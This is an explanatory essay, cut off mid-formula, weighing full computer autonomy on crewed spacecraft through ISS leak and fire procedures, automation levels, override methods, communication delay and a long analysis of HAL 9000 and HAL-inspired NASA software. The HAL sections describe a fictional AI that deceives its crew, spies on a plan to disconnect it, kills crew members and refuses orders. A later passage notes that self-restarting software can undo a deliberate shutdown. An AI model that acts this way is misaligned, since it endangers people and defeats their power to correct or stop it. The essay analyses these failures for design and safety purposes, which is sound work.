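# Should a computer command a crewed spacecraft? The case for and against full autonomy

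## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Computers already do much of the work of running a crewed spacecraft, including controlling its orientation, monitoring life support and raising the alarm when something breaks. The debate over full autonomy is about whether they should also make the operational decisions without waiting for a person to agree. It also covers what power the crew should keep to overrule the computer, and what changes when the computer can hold a conversation. Language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce language) can now do this and, given tools, can also operate equipment. The best-known fictional example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which some people treat as a warning and others as a design model.

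Flight controllers on Earth, the crew or the onboard computer can make an operational decision in space, such as how to respond to an air leak.

### Who closes the hatch

The International Space Station is made up of modules with hatches between them. If one module leaks, closing its hatch saves the air in the rest, but the crew can no longer use that module.

When the leak is slow, people on the ground have time to make the decision. Air has been escaping since 2019 from the PrK, a small transfer compartment attached to the Russian module Zvezda. *Astronauts on International Space Station take shelter in SpaceX Dragon* (Wall, 2026) reports that NASA directed five of the station's crew to shelter in a docked capsule on 5 June 2026, while cosmonauts worked on a repair. *Россия может навсегда закрыть часть МКС* (bb.lv, 2026), citing the journalist Anatoly Zak, reports that Roscosmos, the Russian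 space agency, is now preparing to shut the compartment's hatch for good. Neither agency has confirmed the plan, but if it goes ahead, the decision to close the hatch will have taken about seven years.

The crew also make this decision when a leak is fast. In *Crew response to rapid station depressurization*, Thirsk (2015) describes the drill he learned as an astronaut on the station. The crew gather, read a handheld pressure gauge and check that their escape vehicles are not the source. Then they close a hatch partway along the station and watch the gauge. If the pressure keeps falling, the leak is on their side of the hatch. They repeat this until they have narrowed the leak to one module, which they patch or seal off. Everyone stays on the same side of the hatch as the escape vehicle, because a jammed hatch could otherwise strand somebody.

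How long they can go on searching depends on what the crew call the reserve time, the minutes left until the pressure reaches 490 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). At that pressure critical equipment stops working and the crew risk oxygen starvation. Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, give the formula, which with positive signs throughout reads:

reserve time = P × ln(P / 490) / R

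P is the present pressure in mmHg and R is the rate at which it is falling, in mmHg per minute. The formula uses a logarithm because air leaves more slowly as the pressure drops. For a cabin at 750 mmHg that is losing 10 mmHg a minute, it gives a reserve time of about 32 minutes. The crew must stop searching, retreat to a safe place and close the hatch behind them once the reserve time is down to 10 minutes, so in this example they have about 22 minutes to search.

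The computer already handles much of the response to rapid pressure loss. *International Space Station (ISS) Responses to Rapid Depressurization* (Curry and Prokhorov, 2002) describes station software that detects the loss and responds to it. On an alarm, the software closes the valves that lead overboard, stops the fans, cuts off any automatic supply of gas (which would distort the measurement of the leak), switches off equipment that low pressure would damage and calculates the reserve time. In the Russian segment, airflow sensors and an algorithm can help identify the leaking module. The crew still close the hatches. Automating that step would require a motor on each hatch and a rule for when to run it. The rule would have to account for a person being on the wrong side of the hatch, which the drill is meant to prevent.

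### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out a task by rules that people set in advance, such as closing valves in response to a pressure alarm. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors design standard, defines it more broadly, as a device independently performing any function that a human used to perform. The narrower definition is more useful for spacecraft because it separates automation from vehicle autonomy.

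Vehicle autonomy is the spacecraft's ability to choose and carry out actions without instructions from crew or ground. Choice is its defining feature. *Autonomous Operations*, a NASA talk by Korsmeyer, defines autonomy as being able to choose independently how to act to achieve goals. *Artificial Intelligence* (Frank, 2019) describes a simulation built by a NASA project in which software ran an empty space habitat, including its power supply and part of its life support. The software monitored 208 measurements, could respond to 159 different faults, and made a new plan every five minutes or whenever something failed. People had written only the constraints that any plan had to respect, and the software produced the plans itself.

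Crew autonomy, by contrast, is the crew's ability to run the mission without real-time help from mission control, whether or not software helps them. *AMO EXPRESS*, a paper on a NASA experiment aboard the station, adds that a distant crew needs the authority to make decisions as well as the capability. Crews today have little of either. *Mission Operational Autonomy* contrasts the station, where astronauts have low autonomy and constant contact with mission control, with HI-SEAS, a habitat for analog missions (simulated space missions on Earth with an isolated crew). Crews at HI-SEAS have run their days almost entirely on their own, with a 20-minute communication delay.

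Crew autonomy and vehicle autonomy can increase separately. The station experiment increased crew autonomy a little and vehicle autonomy hardly at all, although the task was highly automated. After a single action by an operator, the software switched on and configured a rack of experiments, a job that normally occupies three flight controllers. The script issued 59 commands and monitored 236 items of data. But flight controllers still decided when the astronauts would start the task, and the software followed a procedure that people had written.

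Full autonomy, the subject of the dispute, goes furthest, because the computer selects and executes operational decisions without human approval. A crew could be fully independent of Earth without such a computer if it had the training and enough people to do the work. But the *AMO EXPRESS* paper points out that a small crew cannot take over everything the ground does now, so the vehicle has to do some of it.

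### What mission control does

Crewed spacecraft are highly automated but still depend on large teams on Earth, whose work a computer in full command would have to take over. Every active space mission, including robotic ones, relies on human control, according to Stahl's *Exploration on autopilot* (2025). For a crewed flight, NASA keeps 15 to 20 specialists in the front room of mission control. With the experts in the back rooms, the daytime network includes more than 80 people, according to *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2024).

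Frank divides their work during a mission into four functions:

- **Monitoring** establishes what state the spacecraft is in. One controller follows the power system, another the vehicle's orientation. On the station, controllers can spot a slow leak from the trend in the pressure data before any alarm sounds.
- **Planning** settles what the spacecraft and crew will do, and when. Separate teams plan the angle of the solar arrays and the astronauts' day, and then have to reconcile the two.
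- **Execution** means sending the commands and checking that they had the expected result. It includes checking that the astronauts have done their share.
- **Fault management** is detecting a failure, finding its cause and restoring the system or making it safe. Faults often come in bunches, and the controllers have to work out which one caused the others.

Putting all this on the ground made sense because it let NASA fly smaller crews in simpler, lighter vehicles at lower cost, and the radio delay near Earth hardly mattered.

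Software can take on a good deal of monitoring, planning and execution, as the habitat and the rack suggest. Fault management is harder to hand over. Parisi and colleagues say that mission control currently does almost all the creative problem-solving, and they expect the crew to take it over on the way to Mars. *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration* (Wu and Vera, 2019) reports on a 2018 NASA meeting of 59 specialists about faults that get past the automatic systems. The tools of that time could solve only problems similar to earlier ones, and humans solved the rest with critical thinking and knowledge of the field. That judgement is eight years old and predates today's language models, so it is a better guide to what the job involves than to what a machine can now do.

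The division of labour can change during a voyage. A ship orbiting Mars may need a different division than it did a day out from Earth. Frank (2014), in *Autonomous Mission Operations Roadmap*, asks when responsibility should pass from flight controllers to crew, or from crew to vehicle, and by what process.

### Stages of a task and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so "Should the computer decide?" is too coarse a question even for a single emergency.

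One example, which Chen and colleagues describe in detail, is a fire in the American part of the station. Smoke detectors acquire the information automatically by measuring how particles scatter light, although a crew member who smells burning can also press the alarm. Software does the first part of the analysis. It announces a fire only after three readings in a row exceed the threshold, which reduces false alarms. If a fire smoulders behind a panel, a person has to find it with a handheld gas analyser.

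Selection and execution are more mixed, with the early steps almost fully automated and the later ones almost entirely human. The designers selected the first few steps years earlier, and the software executes them by stopping the ventilation, halting the flow of oxygen and, if the smoke comes from a rack, cutting power to it. The crew choose whether and where to fight the fire, and they operate the extinguisher. The station's commander decides whether to evacuate, consulting mission control when possible.

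Engineers grade automation on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a shortlist, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it does so after a set time unless a human vetoes it. From level 7 up, it acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always reports what it did at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only the events it selects at level 9. At level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the human.

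Cutting power to a smoking rack is at about level 7 and evacuation is near level 1, so an average of the two would not describe either task.

People often use "full autonomy" to mean different levels of the scale. If it means that the computer needs no human approval, it begins at level 6, where a person can still say no. Someone may therefore be defending level 6 while an opponent is attacking level 10.

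### Ways to override a computer

Human override is any way a person can stop, veto, replace or switch off the computer's action. It takes several forms, which require different things from the crew.

A veto blocks an action before it happens. A computer that controls motorised hatches might announce that it will seal a module in 30 seconds, and a crew member inside could forbid it. The veto works only if the crew member notices the announcement, understands it and can reach the control in time.

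Interruption means stopping an action while it is under way. A hatch or an engine burn can be stopped halfway, but a partial burn may leave the ship on a worse path than a full burn or none. Some actions, such as firing an explosive bolt, can't be stopped partway.

Manual control, in a narrower sense than the everyday one, means that a person directly commands the vehicle's flight path or attitude, for instance by flying the last metres of a docking by hand. The person has to do the computer's job as well as stop it, and so needs to be in practice. NASA's rules for human rating, the certification that a space system is safe enough to carry people, cover manual control separately from other forms of override.

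The last resort is to shut the computer down, as the surviving astronaut does to HAL. On the station, the crew or ground controllers can do this on a small scale by disabling the smoke-detection algorithm. Shutting down a computer that runs the whole ship would also remove every service that was working properly, so the crew would need substitutes for those services. Station crews, for example, learn to work out the reserve time with a gauge and a watch in case no computer is available.

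### How long an answer from Earth takes

All of this would matter less if a crew could always ask Houston. The light delay, the time a radio signal needs to cross the distance between ship and Earth, sets the limit. A crew who put a question to mission control will wait for:

waiting time = 2 × distance / speed of light + time the ground needs to decide

The one-way signal delay to the Moon is about 1.3 seconds, because the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away and light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second. The delay to Mars ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes as Earth and Mars move around the Sun. Jupiter orbits at 5.2 times Earth's distance from the Sun, so if both orbits are treated as circles, its distance from Earth varies between 4.2 and 6.2 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel from the Sun to Earth, so the delay to Jupiter is about 35 to 52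 minutes. The last column below assumes that controllers on the ground take five minutes to decide.

| Destination | Light delay, one way | Light delay, there and back | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds | about 5 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 44 minutes | 11 to 49 minutes |
| Jupiter | 35 to 52 minutes | 70 to 104 minutes | 75 to 109 minutes |

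Signals can take longer to arrive than the speed of light alone would require. Parisi and colleagues expect round trips of 4 to 14 seconds on the Artemis missions to the Moon, compared with about 3 seconds during Apollo. When the Sun is between Earth and Mars, no signal gets through for nearly two weeks at a time.

How much the wait matters depends on the fault's time to effect, the time between its start and the point at which harm can no longer be prevented. Suppose the leak with a reserve time of 32 minutes happened on a ship at Mars, and the crew called Earth at once. With Mars at its nearest, advice would arrive after 11 minutes, halfway through the search. With Mars at its farthest, it would arrive after 49 minutes, 17 minutes after the pressure had reached the limit. In that case the crew or the computer would have to act without Earth's help, and the delay alone does not determine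 which of them should. Chen and colleagues calculate that with a slow leak of 0.45 kilograms of air a day, the station would take about 157 days to go from the top of its normal pressure range to the bottom. A crew with that leak could consult Earth even from Jupiter.

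## HAL 9000 as a fictional case and a design model

Stanley Kubrick directed *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and wrote it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. In its central voyage, the ship Discovery carries five astronauts toward Jupiter. Three are hibernating. The other two, David Bowman and Frank Poole, have little to do because the ship's computer, HAL, navigates, maintains life support, operates the doors and manages the link with Earth. The ship is about 80 million miles from Earth when the trouble starts, so a signal takes around seven minutes each way.

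### How the accident happened

An accident report on the film's version would run roughly as follows.

1. HAL reports that the AE-35, a unit that keeps the main antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.
2. Bowman goes outside in a pod, a small one-person craft, and brings the unit in. He and Poole test it and find nothing wrong.
3. HAL proposes putting the unit back and letting it fail, which would settle the matter. Mission control agrees, but adds that its own HAL 9000, a twin of the one on board, thinks the onboard computer has made a mistake. HAL blames human error.
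4. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk. HAL does not respond to an order to turn the pod, so they assume that it cannot follow them. They agree to disconnect HAL if the unit turns out to be sound. HAL reads their lips through the window.
5. Poole goes outside to put the unit back. HAL drives his pod at him and kills him.
6. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body and leaves his helmet behind. While he is away, HAL switches off the life support of the three hibernating astronauts.
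7. Bowman returns and asks HAL to open the pod bay doors. HAL refuses.
8. Bowman opens an emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, fires the explosive bolts on the pod's own door and crosses the gap without a helmet.
9. He climbs into HAL's core and pulls out its modules one at a time until it stops. A recording then starts to play. It explains the real purpose of the mission, which HAL had known from the beginning.

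The predicted fault allowed three days for a decision, and an exchange with Earth took about a quarter of an hour, so the crew had time to check the computer's claim. Their own test and HAL's twin computer on Earth both indicated that HAL was at fault, and the crew correctly concluded that it was. They failed at the next stage because HAL learned of their plan to disconnect it and could choose when to act. It waited until each man in turn was outside the ship. Station crews practise their leak drill to prevent a similar danger, in which a closed hatch cuts someone off.

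### The motive in the film, the novel and the sequel

The film never makes clear why HAL turned on the crew. HAL tells Bowman that it knew about the plan to disconnect it, and that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Neither statement explains the false alarm about the antenna, which came before anyone had thought of disconnection. HAL may have raised it by honest mistake, to test the crew or as a pretext to cut the link with Earth. Journalists supply their own explanations. Smithsonian Magazine's *When We Go to Mars, Will We Have a Real-Life HAL 9000* says in one paragraph that HAL turned on the crew to save the mission, and in another that it did so to preserve itself.

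Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, attributes HAL's errors to conflicting instructions. HAL has a general duty to relay information accurately but special orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. Dennett and Stork (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quote Clarke's description of a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth" that slowly destroys HAL's integrity. HAL starts to make mistakes and, like a neurotic, would deny them.

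Clarke repeats the diagnosis in his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982). HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, restarts the computer and works out that killing the crew would have let HAL obey both instructions, since nobody would have been left to deceive. The fault then lies with the source of the orders, a space official named Heywood Floyd in the book and the White House in the 1984 film. Chandra later tells HAL that it will probably be destroyed so that the humans can escape, and HAL cooperates.

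The two versions of the original story differ in ways that matter to a designer:

| | Film | Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants HAL disconnected | Bowman and Poole, in secret | Their superiors on Earth, whose message HAL cuts off by faking an antenna failure |
| How the hibernating crew die | HAL switches off their life support | HAL lets the ship's air out while Bowman is waking them |
| What saves Bowman | An airlock he can open by hand | An emergency chamber with its own oxygen and a spacesuit |
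| Why HAL kills | Left open | Its orders conflict |

People who cite HAL tend to merge these accounts, but each implies a different remedy. If HAL killed to survive, the danger lies in how a machine responds to being shut down, a problem researchers have studied formally. In Clarke's explanation, the danger lies in HAL's conflicting instructions, and researchers now build similar conflicts into tests of AI models. If the antenna report was an ordinary error that escalated, the ship mainly needed better checks.

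Clarke also tried another kind of failure in an early draft. The computer, then called Athena, refuses to let Bowman leave the ship to retrieve a drifting antenna because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. He has to alter the program before he can go, while the antenna drifts further away. The failure comes from a rule written without this case in mind, rather than from madness or fear, and the human override works but takes too long. This is arguably a more useful story for engineers than HAL's.

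### What made the failure lethal

A false report about an antenna hurts nobody. Five features of the ship and its management turned this one into four deaths.

The main flaw in HAL's design is that a single system controlled the pods, doors, life support and antenna. Whatever went wrong in HAL's diagnosis of the AE-35 unit could therefore also affect unrelated equipment. In both the film and the novel, Bowman survives by using something HAL does not control. A backup protects against a computer only if the computer cannot operate it, and that principle is sound even though the ending required Bowman to survive.

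The crew also did not know one of HAL's objectives, so they judged its behaviour against the wrong purpose and could not see which requests or remarks were odd. In Clarke's account, secrecy also kept HAL from asking the crew to resolve the conflict in its orders, because it had to hide that conflict from them. Someone on Earth might have noticed the conflict, but the two people who worked with HAL every day could not.

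HAL was also believed to be infallible. It describes its series as "foolproof and incapable of error", and if that is true, any disagreement must be the humans' fault. Dennett, a philosopher, calls this the weakest point in Clarke's narrative. The H in HAL stands for "heuristically", and a heuristic is a shortcut that lets a program skip most of the possibilities. Chess shows why such shortcuts are necessary. Each side has 20 possible opening moves, which makes 400 positions after one move each, and after five moves each the number runs into the trillions. A program that discards most of them unexamined will sometimes discard the right one. Dennett quotes Alan Turing's 1946 remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. A computer clever enough to command Discovery would make mistakes, and its designers should have planned for them.

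The twin computer on Earth gave the correct second opinion, but it could only advise, and its advice reached the ship through an antenna whose pointing was in dispute. In the novel, HAL exploits this weakness directly. Comparing two computers of the same design is also a poor check, because a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which one. The crew's bench test resolved the disagreement, but they then agreed to a further test that HAL had proposed, which sent Poole outside the ship.

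Shutting HAL down was possible but difficult. No one had ever disconnected a 9000 computer. The crew would have had to cut its higher functions while leaving the automatic systems running, which required entering the core and removing modules by hand. They had nowhere private to plan this, and they had checked whether HAL could hear them but not whether it could see them. The override worked when Bowman used it, but by then it could save only him. It also gave the crew no quick way to veto a pod's movement or open the bay doors from outside.

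These features are not equally important. Telling the crew the mission's purpose would have prevented the disaster only if Clarke is right about HAL's motive. Putting the doors and the hibernation chambers beyond HAL's control would have saved lives whether HAL was frightened, confused or simply mistaken. A designer with a limited budget should favor limits of this kind, because they work even if nobody understands the machine's reasons.

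### What the crew could and could not hear

In its conversations with the crew, HAL gives several hints that something is wrong, the earliest during a chess game. Murray Campbell, one of the IBM engineers behind the chess computer Deep Blue, analyses the scene in a chapter that *HAL ORIGINS* reprints. HAL, playing Black against Poole, announces a winning line that includes "Queen to Bishop Three". In the notation HAL is using, each player counts the rows from their own side, so the correct name is Queen to Bishop Six. Poole does not notice the mistake and barely looks at the board before he resigns. Campbell takes this as a sign that it has never occurred to Poole that HAL could be wrong. The scene illustrates automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence, though Campbell cannot say whether Kubrick put the error there on purpose.

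Campbell also notes that in the same game HAL plays a move that is not the best available but sets a trap for a player of Poole's strength. Deep Blue would not have done so, because it assumed that its opponent would always find the best reply. HAL seems to have a model of what Poole is likely to miss. Such a model is useful in a tutor or a crewmate, but a machine with something to hide could use it to predict what the people best placed to catch it are likely to miss.

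HAL gives a plainer hint just before the antenna alarm, when it tells Bowman that it can't shake the suspicion that there are some very odd things about the mission. Bowman guesses that HAL is compiling a psychological report on the crew, HAL says that it is, and the conversation moves on to the AE-35. If Bowman had asked what HAL knew about the mission, HAL would at least have had to tell the truth or lie outright. The men had another chance to question HAL when it claimed that the fault must lie with humans, and both did become suspicious at that point.

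The crew's conversations with HAL revealed nothing about the secret orders, the lip-reading or the decision to act, which led to the deaths on board. HAL sounds much the same when it plays chess and when it locks Bowman out. Kubrick wanted a bland voice, and the actor, Douglas Rain, recorded his part in a day and a half with only HAL's lines, so his tone could hardly reflect plot details he had not read. A shipboard computer's voice is also designed, and it need not change with what the machine is doing. People expect it to change because human colleagues often sound different when they are lying or under strain.

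Bowman tells a television interviewer that HAL's makers programmed it to act as if it has genuine emotions so that it would be easier to talk to, and that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real. Later, when Bowman is about to disconnect it, HAL assures him that it is enthusiastic about the mission and wants to help. Dennett places that speech somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy, and argues that any being able to mean such a sentence must also be able to say it without meaning it. The crew's best evidence about HAL came from a test bench and a second computer rather than from anything HAL said.

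### HAL as an argument

Engineers and philosophers examined the case most fully in *HAL's Legacy*, a collection that the computer scientist David Stork edited in 1996. In his introduction, which also appears in *HAL ORIGINS*, Stork compares HAL with the machines of the time. Computers had caught up with HAL in narrowly defined tasks such as chess, but were far behind in language and common sense, which have no clear limits. This is no longer true of language, because language models now converse about as fluently as HAL does. Stork's observation about reliability remains more accurate. He noted that engineers had good techniques for making hardware reliable over a long mission but weaker ones for software, which is the part of HAL that fails.

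Don Norman, who writes on how people use technology, contributed a chapter on living in space with computers for long periods. In Stork's summary, Norman asks designers to consider the "softer" side of thinking, including emotions and mistakes, as well as logic. Discovery's designers seem to have assumed instead that the computer was flawless and that the crew had no reason to question it.

Dennett's essay considers whether HAL could be guilty of murder. The law requires a guilty mind, which can consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence, and needs no feelings. Dennett argues that Deep Blue already had rudimentary purposes and beliefs, confined to chess, and that it made sense to credit Deep Blue, rather than its programmers, with its victories. To be blamed, a machine must also be able to form beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL appears to meet this requirement,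 since it remarks on its own suspicions and finds them hard to put out of mind.

Dennett then considers what might excuse HAL. It might have been insane, if the conflict had unbalanced something that works like emotion. It might have been so indoctrinated that it could no longer respond to reasons. Or it might have acted under duress, because it expected disconnection to end its existence. Dennett points out that Bowman removes HAL's modules without destroying them, so disconnection is closer to putting someone in a coma than to killing them. If HAL did not know that, its trainers may be to blame for not telling it.

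Assigning blame after an accident does not protect a ship beforehand, and it would not have helped Poole. But it matters for full autonomy because someone has to answer for a decision that no human approved. If HAL has a good excuse, responsibility passes back to the people who trained it and wrote its orders, as it does in Clarke's sequel. Stork, introducing the essay again in 2020, expected that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters will be that of a person misusing AI.

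Others have used HAL as a design model. Ellen Stofan, a former chief scientist of NASA, told a conference on deep space travel, "I keep saying, we need a nice HAL," according to a Smithsonian Magazine article published on the film's fiftieth anniversary. She cited the delay in getting an answer from Houston.

The argument for some kind of onboard help is strong, but "nice" is an odd word for what HAL lacked, since it was already courteous, attentive and good company. The crew would have been safer with a less polite computer that could not open the airlocks.

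Jeremy Frank, a NASA computer scientist, agreed in the same article that a Mars crew will need some automation, but he was more cautious about how much. A real HAL would have to run many systems that were not designed to work together, on a ship with limited power, and its makers would have to describe in advance the situations it might meet. Frank found it hard to imagine a computer replacing everyone in mission control. He also thought it unnecessary, because a crew on the way to Mars can still consult Earth about anything that is not urgent. He advised astronauts to treat the AI as one more part of the system and to remember that "sometimes your system lies to you", which Poole failed to do when he played chess with HAL.

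Steve Chien, who led the artificial intelligence group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wanted AI to take over routine upkeep so that astronauts could do science. He took seriously the fear of a computer going wrong, and said the question comes up with every system his group builds. More complex systems interact in ways that are harder to predict, and nobody can foresee how a machine that keeps learning will respond to every situation, which makes fail-safes hard to write. Chien saw the greatest need for autonomy on uncrewed missions, such as a probe in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa, beyond the reach of radio. This supports full autonomy for such probes but leaves open whether a computer should command a ship with a crew.

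### Hazard and probability

A fictional accident can show that a hazard exists by tracing a series of individually plausible steps from a given design to a disaster. Safety engineers look for such series deliberately, but a good novelist may find one they missed. Anyone who proposes a ship's computer can use its design documents to check whether the same steps are possible. For the accident in the film, that means checking whether a fault in one program can reach both the doors and the life support, and whether the computer has instructions that the crew have not seen.

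The story is not evidence of how likely such a disaster is, because Kubrick and Clarke chose the outcome and their plot needed the computer to fail. Its detail is also misleading, since each added step makes the account more vivid but less likely as a whole. If the disaster needs five steps, and each has a one in ten chance of following the one before, the full sequence happens once in 100,000 voyages. Those numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones for HAL. The design's total risk would also be higher than the figure for this one sequence, because the same ship could kill its crew in many other ways.

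Fiction can also supply examples for either side. In Clarke's sequel, HAL sacrifices itself to save a crew, and a supporter of full autonomy could cite that as fairly as an opponent cites HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors. A film about astronauts who died while waiting 40 minutes for a reply from Houston would support autonomy, but it would be no better as evidence than *2001*.

### A planner named after HAL

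Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center seriously used HAL as a design model. *The HAL 9000 Space Operating System Real-Time Planning Engine Design and Operations* (2012), by Stetson, Watson and Shaughnessy, describes software meant to move mission control's work onto the spacecraft. The engineers made HAL stand for Higher Active Logic, and one of their test scenarios is a crewed voyage to the moons of Jupiter.

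Unlike HAL, which is a single mind, the Marshall design has nine planning programs that divide up work such as power, life support, communications, propulsion and navigation. They must agree before the plan changes. If the ship must dodge debris, the navigation program adds a manoeuvre and sends the new plan to the others. The propulsion program works out which thrusters must fire and for how long, and the power program works out which switches must supply the valves. If the turn also breaks the antenna's line of sight to Earth, the communications program has to plan for a different transmitter.

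Each program passes or fails the proposed change and gives one of four kinds of reason for a failure: an unavailable resource, two activities that need the same resource at once, a broken limit or rule, or a timing conflict. The program that proposed the change then amends and resubmits it. If the plan still fails after five rounds, the software refers it to the astronauts, who can edit and resubmit it or approve it despite the rejection. When a plan passes, a safety program checks the whole plan for broken rules, and then all nine programs switch to it together.

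On the ten-level scale of automation, routine replanning in this system is at level 7 or above, because the software can change the plan and carry it out without asking. Stetson and colleagues had not yet settled which changes the crew must be told about. This is a serious gap, because a crew cannot object to a change they never hear about. When there is disagreement, the level drops sharply and people make the decision. On Discovery, by contrast, HAL had the most freedom when its judgement was in doubt.

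The Jupiter scenario shows what the crew might have to decide. The ship meets more debris than expected and uses too much of the fuel that controls its orientation. The propulsion program warns that the fuel will run out before the planned departure. Chances to leave Jupiter come 13 months apart, so the crew have to take the early one, two months after arrival, and fit the most important science into the time left. The software replans the details and tells Earth, but the crew choose the aims. Stetson and colleagues describe the system as able to run the ship but dependent on people to direct the mission.

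The programs are supposed never to approve a plan that breaks a resource limit, so such a plan can go ahead only if a human uses this kind of override. A tired crew could then burn the fuel they need to get home, even though nine programs had correctly rejected the plan. The engineers accepted that danger to guard against the risk that the software would reject the only plan that could save the ship.

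The exchange of plans would not have caught HAL's original mistake, because the programs check only whether a plan fits the ship's resources and rules. If the communications program wrongly predicted that an antenna unit would fail, the others would approve the repair as long as it did not clash with their own plans. Agreement among the nine programs is therefore weak evidence that the reason for a plan is true, although it is good evidence that the plan is consistent.

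The design allows for the crew's everyday needs in a way the film does not. If an astronaut switches on a toaster without warning, the power program detects it, gives it an "anytime" priority and adds it to the plan, so the crew do not have to schedule such small tasks themselves. But most of the system remained a design. The part that carries out procedures had worked on the International Space Station, while the planning programs had only reached the prototype stage. The engineers said that the system "is not artificial intelligence".

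### CASE and the simulated base

Pete Bonasso saw *2001* in 1968, as a student at the US military academy at West Point, and decided to build a computer like HAL. Fifty years later he and his colleagues at the Texas company TRACLabs had a prototype. *CASE* (Bonasso, Hart and colleagues, 2018) describes a cognitive architecture, meaning an arrangement of programs that together perceive, remember, plan and communicate. A planner decides what to do and in what order. A second layer runs the procedures, some fully automatic and some with steps for a person, and a third controls the hardware. All three use a database of the base's equipment and how it fits together. If someone moves a toolbox, the database records that the tools have moved too.

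Like HAL, CASE can control the equipment around its crew, the feature that did most harm on Discovery. Bonasso told The London Economic that HAL had the ship's doors and robot arms for hands and the cameras for eyes, and that CASE has control software for life support, power and rovers. The crew can ask questions, give commands and change goals through a dialogue program. It matches each sentence to a stock of concepts about the base, so if someone asks "Where is the rover?" when the base has two, it asks which one they mean.

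The developers tested CASE on a simulated planetary base with solar panels, batteries, a habitat, robots and a crew of six. In the demonstration they describe, a user chose the tasks and assigned simulated astronauts to them. The planner then arranged ten tasks, some to run in parallel, including supplying power to the habitat, charging a rover and guiding it to two places, and starting the equipment that controls temperature and removes carbon dioxide. The user had to carry out some steps by hand, and the software ran the rest of the plan to the end. *This HAL 9000-Inspired AI Simulation Kept Its Virtual Astronauts Alive* (Choi, 2018) reports that CASE managed a simulated base for about four hours.

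The four-hour run showed that the parts worked together, which Frank had named as one of the hardest problems. But four hours is short for a life-support system that would have to work for years. The astronauts were simulated as well, so the run could not show whether a real crew would keep track of what the software was doing.

According to Choi, CASE carries out a plan only after showing it to people and getting their consent. That puts it at about level 5, below full autonomy. Bonasso also told Choi that nobody at NASA worries about CASE getting out of control, "because it can't do anything it's not programmed to do". A program with no knowledge beyond the base does have few ways to scheme, but this reassurance does not cover the failure Clarke imagined, in which the computer did exactly what its instructions required. IFLScience quotes Bonasso as having "no plans to program paranoia into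 the system", but nobody programmed paranoia into HAL either. In *2010* it results from two orders that each seemed reasonable to the people who gave them.

Requiring the crew's consent deals with part of that problem, since a crew who see the plan can object to it. It protects them less if they approve the plan without reading it closely, much as Poole accepted HAL's claim that he had lost their chess game and resigned.

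The oddest comparison between CASE and HAL concerns shutdown. Bonasso and colleagues wanted the software to survive damage to its computers, so each machine runs a manager program and a spare copy of it. When the developers killed one, the other restarted it. When they killed the database, the managers stopped the programs that depended on it and restarted everything in the right order. The managers can also stop a program on request, which gives the crew a proper way to switch programs off. But a system that repairs itself after an accidental shutdown will also undo a deliberate one, unless its designers give it a way to tell the two apart.

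Only the part of CASE that runs procedures kept a record of what had already happened, so after a breakdown the demonstration had to restart from the beginning. This takes only a little time in a simulation, but the developers point out that on a real base the software would try to start life-support equipment that was already running. The procedure would then fail, and the planner would abandon the plan with no way to recover it.

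## The arguments in theory

People who favour full autonomy usually begin with distance from Earth. Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that communication delays, uncertain surroundings and urgent decisions make both purely manual control and rigid pre-programmed behaviour inadequate for many future missions. Supporters then point to the crew, who have less expertise than mission control, react more slowly than a machine, make mistakes under stress and may be asleep or unconscious when something breaks.

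### Delay removes the ground, not the crew

*Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) describes which jobs move from mission control to the crew as the round-trip delay grows. At about 3 seconds, the crew take over piloting, as they did when landing on the Moon. Somewhere between 5 and 10 seconds, controllers can no longer oversee a task as it happens. With a delay of one to five minutes, the crew must make some urgent decisions alone, and at around 10 minutes they take over all the moment-to-moment running of the ship. Everything beyond 3 seconds is an estimate, because no crew has yet flown with a longer delay.

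Even a short communication delay can disrupt the response to an emergency. During Apollo 13, controllers believed a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, but the usual procedure for saving the navigation data took about 20. They shortened the procedure as they went along, while the three astronauts kept interrupting with questions. Parisi and colleagues think a delay of 5 to 14 seconds could have made that conversation break down.

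In each of these steps, though, the crew takes over the work. Distance is a good reason not to wait for Houston, but the astronauts are as close to the fault as the computer is. The choice between crew and computer depends on how much time there is to respond, which can be calculated for a cabin leak.

Air rushes out of a hole into a vacuum at the speed of sound, a condition that engineers call choked flow. Wheeler, a professor at Brigham Young University, gives the speed at the narrowest point as 314 metres per second for air at room temperature. By then the air has thinned to about 63% of its density in the cabin, so a hole with an area of A square metres drains 198 × A cubic metres of cabin air each second. As the pressure drops, the loss slows in proportion, which makes the fall exponential:

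pressure after t seconds = starting pressure × e^(−t / τ), where τ = V / (198 × A)

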